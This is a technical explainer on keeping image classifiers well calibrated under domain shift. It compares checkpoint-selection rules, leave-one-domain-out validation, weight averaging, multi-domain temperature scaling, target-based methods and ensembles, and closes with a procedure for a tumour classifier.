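Liu and colleagues' rule keeps every checkpoint whose source accuracy is within 0.5 points of the run's best. It then computes NLL and class-wise calibration error (CwECE) on the source validation images and rescales each so that the best remaining checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A checkpoint's final score is the larger of its two rescaled errors:

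$$D = \max\left(\frac{\mathrm{NLL} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\min}}{\mathrm{NLL}_{\max} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\min}},\ \frac{\mathrm{CwECE} - \mathrm{CwECE}_{\min}}{\mathrm{CwECE}_{\max} - \mathrm{CwECE}_{\min}}\right)$$

The rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest score. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Source accuracy | NLL | CwECE | Rescaled errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 83.1% | 0.45 | 1.8 | Excluded | – |
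| 2,100 | 83.6% | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 2,600 | 83.8% | 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.42 and 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 3,000 | 84.0% | 0.62 | 2.0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The checkpoint at step 1,500 has the best probabilities, but its accuracy is too low. The rule picks step 2,600, which is reasonably good on both measures.

Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS, so the 360 runs on the other two datasets are a fairer test. The next table compares the rule's target results with those from choosing the model with the highest source accuracy. The calibration errors are calculated with squared gaps and soft bins, then multiplied by 100.

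| | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.21 points | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| CwECE | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| NLL | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The improvement in calibration is small but consistent enough to be real. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated as the square root of the squared ECE, fell from 16.6 to 15.7 points on OfficeHome and from 30.2 to 29.8 on Terra Incognita. The intervals may be too narrow, because they treat runs that share random seeds as independent.

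The effect varied between algorithms. On OfficeHome, both NLL and CwECE improved for all five. On Terra Incognita, both got worse for CORAL and IRM, and on PACS, both improved only for GroupDRO and VREx.

In 264 of the 540 runs, the rule chose a different checkpoint from the one with the highest source accuracy. Target accuracy fell in 118 of these 264 runs, including 76 where it fell by at least one point. Across all 540 runs, the worst 5% lost three points or more. The half-point limit applies only to source accuracy, so it can't prevent such losses.

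No rule that uses only source data can always find the most accurate checkpoint for the target. Liu and colleagues prove this with two checkpoints that disagree about a single image. If the target contained only that image, either checkpoint could be more accurate, depending on the image's label. The source data would be the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those data must sometimes choose the wrong checkpoint.

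A simpler rule may work just as well. Ranking the eligible checkpoints by NLL alone gave target results that Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish from those of the full rule. Dropping the accuracy limit and choosing the lowest source NLL gave these results (each cell shows target accuracy, squared ECE and NLL):

| Dataset | Highest source accuracy | Liu and colleagues' rule | Lowest source NLL |
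|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 60.9%; 2.77; 4.27 | 61.1%; 2.48; 4.24 | 60.4%; 1.92; 1.73 |
| PACS | 80.7%; 1.63; 0.78 | 80.6%; 1.59; 0.77 | 80.0%; 1.49; 0.69 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.7%; 9.10; 2.34 | 43.0%; 8.90; 2.32 | 42.8%; 8.90; 2.26 |

Choosing the model with the lowest source NLL gives the best target NLL on all three datasets and loses at most 0.7 points of accuracy compared with the full rule. But the NLL averages for OfficeHome are unreliable. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all 65 classes would have an NLL of 4.17, so an average of 4.27 at 61% accuracy means that a few runs, apparently with IRM, had very large losses. When Liu and colleagues repeated the OfficeHome runs, choosing by source accuracy gave an average of 2.12.

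### Validating on a domain left out of training

Source validation images come from the same hospitals as the training images, so they can't show how confident the network will be at a new hospital. Leave-one-domain-out validation comes closer because it tests the network on a source domain left out of training. Liu and colleagues tried it with ERM and VREx on two datasets, measuring accuracy on the left-out domains every 100 steps. They found the step with the highest average accuracy, then trained a network on all the source domains and used its checkpoint from that step.

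A second version keeps only the steps whose accuracy on the left-out domains is within half a point of the best, then ranks them by NLL and class-wise error on those domains. Each cell in the next table gives target accuracy followed by ordinary ECE, computed with absolute gaps, in percentage points.

| | Chosen by source accuracy | Chosen by left-out accuracy | Left-out accuracy, then reliability |
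|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, ERM | 65.8%; 11.7 | 65.8%; 9.3 | 65.7%; 8.6 |
| OfficeHome, VREx | 57.6%; 13.7 | 57.2%; 12.4 | 57.1%; 12.1 |
| Terra Incognita, ERM | 46.2%; 32.3 | 46.2%; 28.6 | 45.9%; 28.6 |
| Terra Incognita, VREx | 40.5%; 26.2 | 39.9%; 22.4 | 40.1%; 21.1 |

Selecting models by their accuracy on left-out domains lowered ECE in every row, by 1.3 to 3.8 points. In the same runs, ranking models by reliability on ordinary source validation images changed ECE by less than a quarter of a point. Averaged over the four rows, ECE was 2.8 points lower with the first method than with the second (95% interval 1.8 to 3.7), with no detectable difference in accuracy. The ECE difference grew to 6.0 points when the left-out domains were also used to choose the hyperparameters, but this result comes from only three repeats. Adding the reliability ranking on left-out domains lowered ECE by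 a further 0.6 points on average (0.1 to 1.2).

Since accuracy hardly changed, the lower ECE must come mainly from lower confidence. One plausible reason is that accuracy on a new domain stops rising earlier in training than accuracy on familiar domains, while confidence keeps growing. Selecting checkpoints by their accuracy on a left-out domain would then favour earlier, less confident ones.

The improvement from left-out validation is similar in size to the effect of changing the training method. On Terra Incognita, left-out validation lowered ERM's ECE by 3.7 points without reducing accuracy, while switching to VREx lowered it by 6.1 points but also reduced accuracy. On OfficeHome, left-out validation lowered ECE by 2.3 points, while switching to VREx raised it by 2.1.

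A study therefore has to use the same selection rule for every method. If it chose VREx by left-out accuracy and ERM by source accuracy, VREx's advantage in ECE would grow from 6.1 to 9.9 points on Terra Incognita, and its disadvantage on OfficeHome would shrink from 2.1 to 0.8 points.

### Averaging weights across checkpoints

A developer can also average the weights of several checkpoints instead of choosing one. SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights at every training step from when source validation loss stops improving until it has clearly risen. Liu and colleagues tested an approximate version that averages checkpoints 100 steps apart. They reran all five algorithms on OfficeHome, for 180 runs.

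| | Target accuracy | Squared ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest source accuracy | 60.9% | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Liu and colleagues' rule | 61.0% | 2.36 | 2.12 |
| Averaged weights, new BatchNorm statistics | 62.6% | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Averaged weights, old BatchNorm statistics | 48.4% | 11.99 | 9,567 |

Averaging improved every measure more than reselecting a checkpoint did. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell by about 2.2 points, from 16.2 to 14.0. Much of the improvement in calibration could therefore come from the higher accuracy.

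The last row shows the result of averaging weights without recomputing the batch normalisation (BatchNorm) statistics, which are a mean and variance stored during training. Averaging the weights changes the network's internal values, so the stored statistics no longer match them. In the successful version, Liu and colleagues recomputed the statistics from 500 batches of source training images. With the old statistics, the median NLL was a normal 1.99, but NLL was above 100 in 16 of the 180 runs, so a team that tested only one or two runs could easily miss the problem.

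They didn't recompute the statistics for a single checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

### Fitting a temperature on several domains

A temperature fitted on source images can make confidence worse on the target. Suppose a network is right on 95% of held-out source photographs, with an average confidence of 92%. The best temperature for these photographs is below one, which raises confidence. If the same network is right on only 60% of target sketches, with an average confidence of 75%, applying that temperature widens the existing 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

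Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, found this problem on OfficeHome. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on one domain and tested it on another, covering all 12 ordered pairs of domains. Fitting a temperature on the training domain raised target ECE in nine of the 12 pairs and raised the average from 8.7 to 10.5 points.

With several source domains, Liu and colleagues' source temperatures improved target ECE in only five of ten combinations of dataset and algorithm. Scaling with these temperatures also removed the selection rule's small advantage. Before scaling, average squared ECE was 5.48 with the rule and 5.58 without it. After scaling, it was 4.99 with the rule and 5.00 without it.

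Gong and colleagues instead fit the temperature on labelled domains that the network didn't train on. Their argument assumes covariate shift and, as in multicalibration, weights images by a density ratio. Let $\ell$ be the NLL of one image at some temperature, and let $w(x)$ be the density of image $x$ in the target divided by its density in the calibration domains. The average of $w$ over the calibration domains is 1, so

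$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{C}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell]\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{C}[(1-w)\,\ell]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{C}(w)\;\mathbb{E}_{C}[\ell^2]}$$

where $C$ stands for the calibration domains and $T$ for the target. A temperature that works on the calibration domains should also work on the target if $w$ varies little. Suppose half the target slides are blurred. If 10% of the calibration slides are blurred, the variance of $w$ is 1.8, and if 40% are, it is 0.04. Using more varied calibration domains makes it more likely that they contain enough images like those in the target. If the target contains images unlike any in the calibration domains, the bound says nothing.

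Gong and colleagues tested three ways to use these domains. The simplest fits one temperature to all the calibration images. The second sorts them into eight or nine clusters by their features, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a test image the temperature of the nearest cluster. The third uses linear regression to predict the temperature from the features. On DomainNet they trained on two domains and calibrated on three others. These are the average target ECEs, in percentage points:

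| | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| Temperature from the training domains | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| One temperature from other domains | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Temperature from regression | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Average of the three methods' logits | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Temperature from labelled target images | 3.9 | 2.0 |

On DomainNet, fitting one temperature on other domains more than halved ECE without changing the network. But this can increase ECE when the target is easy. For a network trained on product pictures and tested on ordinary photographs, ECE rose from 4.6 to 10.8 points. The temperature probably suited harder domains, such as clip art, and made the network underconfident on photographs.

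Setting domains aside for calibration also leaves fewer for training. When Gong and colleagues trained and calibrated on the same three OfficeHome domains, average accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 51.6% when they trained on one. Using the same three domains for both gave an ECE of 7.0, about the same as with separate calibration domains. Separate domains helped mainly on clip art, where a single temperature gave an ECE of 10.0, compared with 16.0 for the network trained and calibrated on all three.

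A team with three hospitals probably shouldn't set aside two of them for calibration. It could instead fit a temperature to the predictions that the networks from leave-one-domain-out validation have already made at their held-out hospitals, then apply that temperature to the final network. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this. The temperature might be somewhat too high, because the validation networks train on fewer hospitals than the final network and may be more overconfident at a new one.

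Another option is to create artificial shifts by distorting the source calibration images. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) do this at several intensities and fit one temperature to all the resulting images. This needs no target images or extra domains. They report that it works as well as a version that uses unlabelled target images to pick the distortion level whose average confidence is closest to the target's. However, blurring or pixelating a slide may affect confidence differently from another hospital's stain.

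Gong and colleagues also ran a small test of whether DG training still helps once a network has a good temperature. They collected images from ten maps in the game StarCraft II, using four for training, four for calibration and two as targets. They compared ordinary training with MLDG, a DG method that simulates transfer between source domains.

| Target ECE | Before calibration | After calibration on other domains |
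|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.4 | 6.3 |
| MLDG | 11.6 | 4.4 |

DG training lowered ECE by 11.7 points before calibration but by only 1.9 points after it. Calibration alone lowered it by 17.1 points. The remaining 1.9-point benefit of DG training could come from MLDG being more accurate, but Gong and colleagues don't give accuracies for this test.

### Using unlabelled images from the target

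Once the fourth hospital has installed its scanner, it can supply unlabelled images. Methods that use these images belong to domain adaptation rather than DG. A recent example is the Expectation Consistency Loss (ECL), which Dong and colleagues proposed in May 2026.

They start from the reason that calibration changes between domains. If $S$ is the list of probabilities that a classifier gives for image $X$, then among images with the same $S$, the true frequency of class $k$ is an average over those images:

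$$P(Y = k \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y = k \mid X) \mid S\bigr]$$

Under covariate shift, $P(Y = k \mid X)$ is the same in the source and the target. The classifier is therefore equally well calibrated in both if this average is the same in both for every $S$, even if the images have quite different distributions.

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to both clear slides, which it classifies correctly 95% of the time, and faint slides, which it classifies correctly 75% of the time. At the source hospitals, three-quarters of the slides at this confidence are clear, so its accuracy is 90%. At the fourth hospital, only a quarter are clear, so its accuracy is 80%. The classifier could avoid this change in accuracy at a given confidence by giving clear slides a higher confidence than faint ones.

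ECL penalises the difference between the two averages during training:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{target}}\,\Bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[P(Y \mid X) \mid S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[P(Y \mid X) \mid S\bigr]\Bigr\|$$

$P(Y \mid X)$ is unknown, so Dong and colleagues estimate it with a second output layer trained and calibrated on source labels. This estimate is the method's weak point, because if the second layer is also overconfident on target images, the loss can be near zero while the classifier is badly calibrated on them. The method also assumes covariate shift, so it isn't designed for spurious features.

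The results are still much better than with a source temperature. This table shows target ECE in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for a ResNet-50 on PACS and a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. PseudoCal, an earlier method, builds artificial calibration data by applying mixup to target images.

| Target | No calibration | Source temperature | PseudoCal | ECL | Target labels |
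|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 22.3 | 20.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| PACS, art paintings | 33.1 | 31.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 25.1 | 24.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| PACS, sketches | 23.1 | 23.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet sketches | 55.8 | 53.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

ECL changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points in these tests. On PACS, it beat PseudoCal by less than a point with this network, so most of the improvement seems to come from having target images rather than from this loss.

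The uncalibrated networks also look weak. Dong and colleagues report only changes in accuracy, but an overconfident classifier with an ECE of 22.3 can be at most 77.7% accurate, and Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 97.4% on the same photographs. Dong and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001 was about three times the highest that Liu and colleagues tried. ECL would have much less error to remove from a well-trained network.

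### Deep ensembles on shifted domains

Ensembles, usually the most reliable method in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, also raise accuracy in DG. *High-Rate Mixout* compares several approaches on DomainBed's five datasets of photographs and drawings, with these average accuracies:

| | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer | Training cost | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.8% | 65.4% | 1 | 1 |
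| Ensemble of 18 networks | 68.8% | 67.0% | 18 | 18 |
| Averaged weights of 18 networks (DiWA) | 69.0% | 67.1% | 18 | 1 |
| High-rate Mixout | 69.1% | 66.3% | About 0.7 | 1 |

Mixout trains one network but randomly resets most of its weights to their pre-trained values at each step, so every step trains a different part of the network. With the ResNet-50, it matched the ensemble with a fraction of the compute. Averaging weights within a single ERM run was nearly as good on OfficeHome, reaching 71.6%, compared with 70.5% for plain ERM and 71.8% for the ensemble.

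These accuracies don't show whether confidence improved, but a measurement in the same paper suggests why an ensemble's confidence might improve. Pairs of partial networks drawn from a Mixout-trained vision transformer predicted different classes for 28% of source images and 43% of images from an unseen art domain.

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence when they disagree. Suppose two networks in a two-class task always report a confidence of 0.9. The confidence of their averaged prediction is 0.9 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree. If disagreement rises from 28% to 43% of images, the ensemble's mean confidence falls from 0.79 to 0.73, although each network still reports 0.9. Unlike a fixed temperature, an ensemble can therefore respond to a shift that nobody anticipated, and it lowers confidence most on the images where its members disagree most. Averaging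 doesn't help when all the members make the same mistake because they rely on the same spurious feature.

Averaging the weights of several networks produces a single network, so there are no separate predictions to disagree at test time. The averaged network may therefore be as accurate as an ensemble but lack the disagreement with which an ensemble responds to shift. A study could test this by comparing the two at equal accuracy on the same domain generalisation targets, with a temperature fitted to each.

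### A procedure for the tumour classifier

The team with data from three hospitals could work in this order:

1. Set aside labelled images at each hospital, and use separate images for choosing a checkpoint and for fitting a temperature. If resampling the images changes the fitted temperature a lot, the set is too small.
2. Train ERM and the DG method from the same pre-trained network, with an equally wide hyperparameter search. If the search picks a penalty weight near zero, the DG model is really another ERM model.
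3. For each setting, train three extra networks that each leave out one hospital. Use accuracy at the left-out hospitals to choose the hyperparameters and the training step. If the best step differs widely between hospitals, it may not suit the fourth hospital either.
4. Among the steps within half a point of the best accuracy, choose the one with the lowest NLL at the left-out hospitals. A very low ECE with accuracy near chance is a sign of an untrained network.
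5. After averaging weights, recompute the BatchNorm statistics and check source NLL in every run. A normal median with a huge average means that some runs have failed.
6. Fit one temperature to the source validation images and another to the predictions at left-out hospitals. If the first is below one and the second above one, the network is underconfident at familiar hospitals and overconfident at new ones, so the second is the safer choice. If each left-out hospital needs a very different temperature, no single value is likely to be reliable.
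7. If the budget allows, train an ensemble of about five networks and fit the temperature after averaging their predictions. Confidence well below accuracy on source images means that the ensemble is too cautious there, which is more likely if the networks also used mixup.
8. Before anyone relies on the probabilities, label about 200 randomly chosen images at the fourth hospital. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, which is small enough to reveal that an average confidence of 92% is too high. If the tumour probabilities are too low across the whole range, tumours are probably more common there than in the training data, and a temperature can't correct that.
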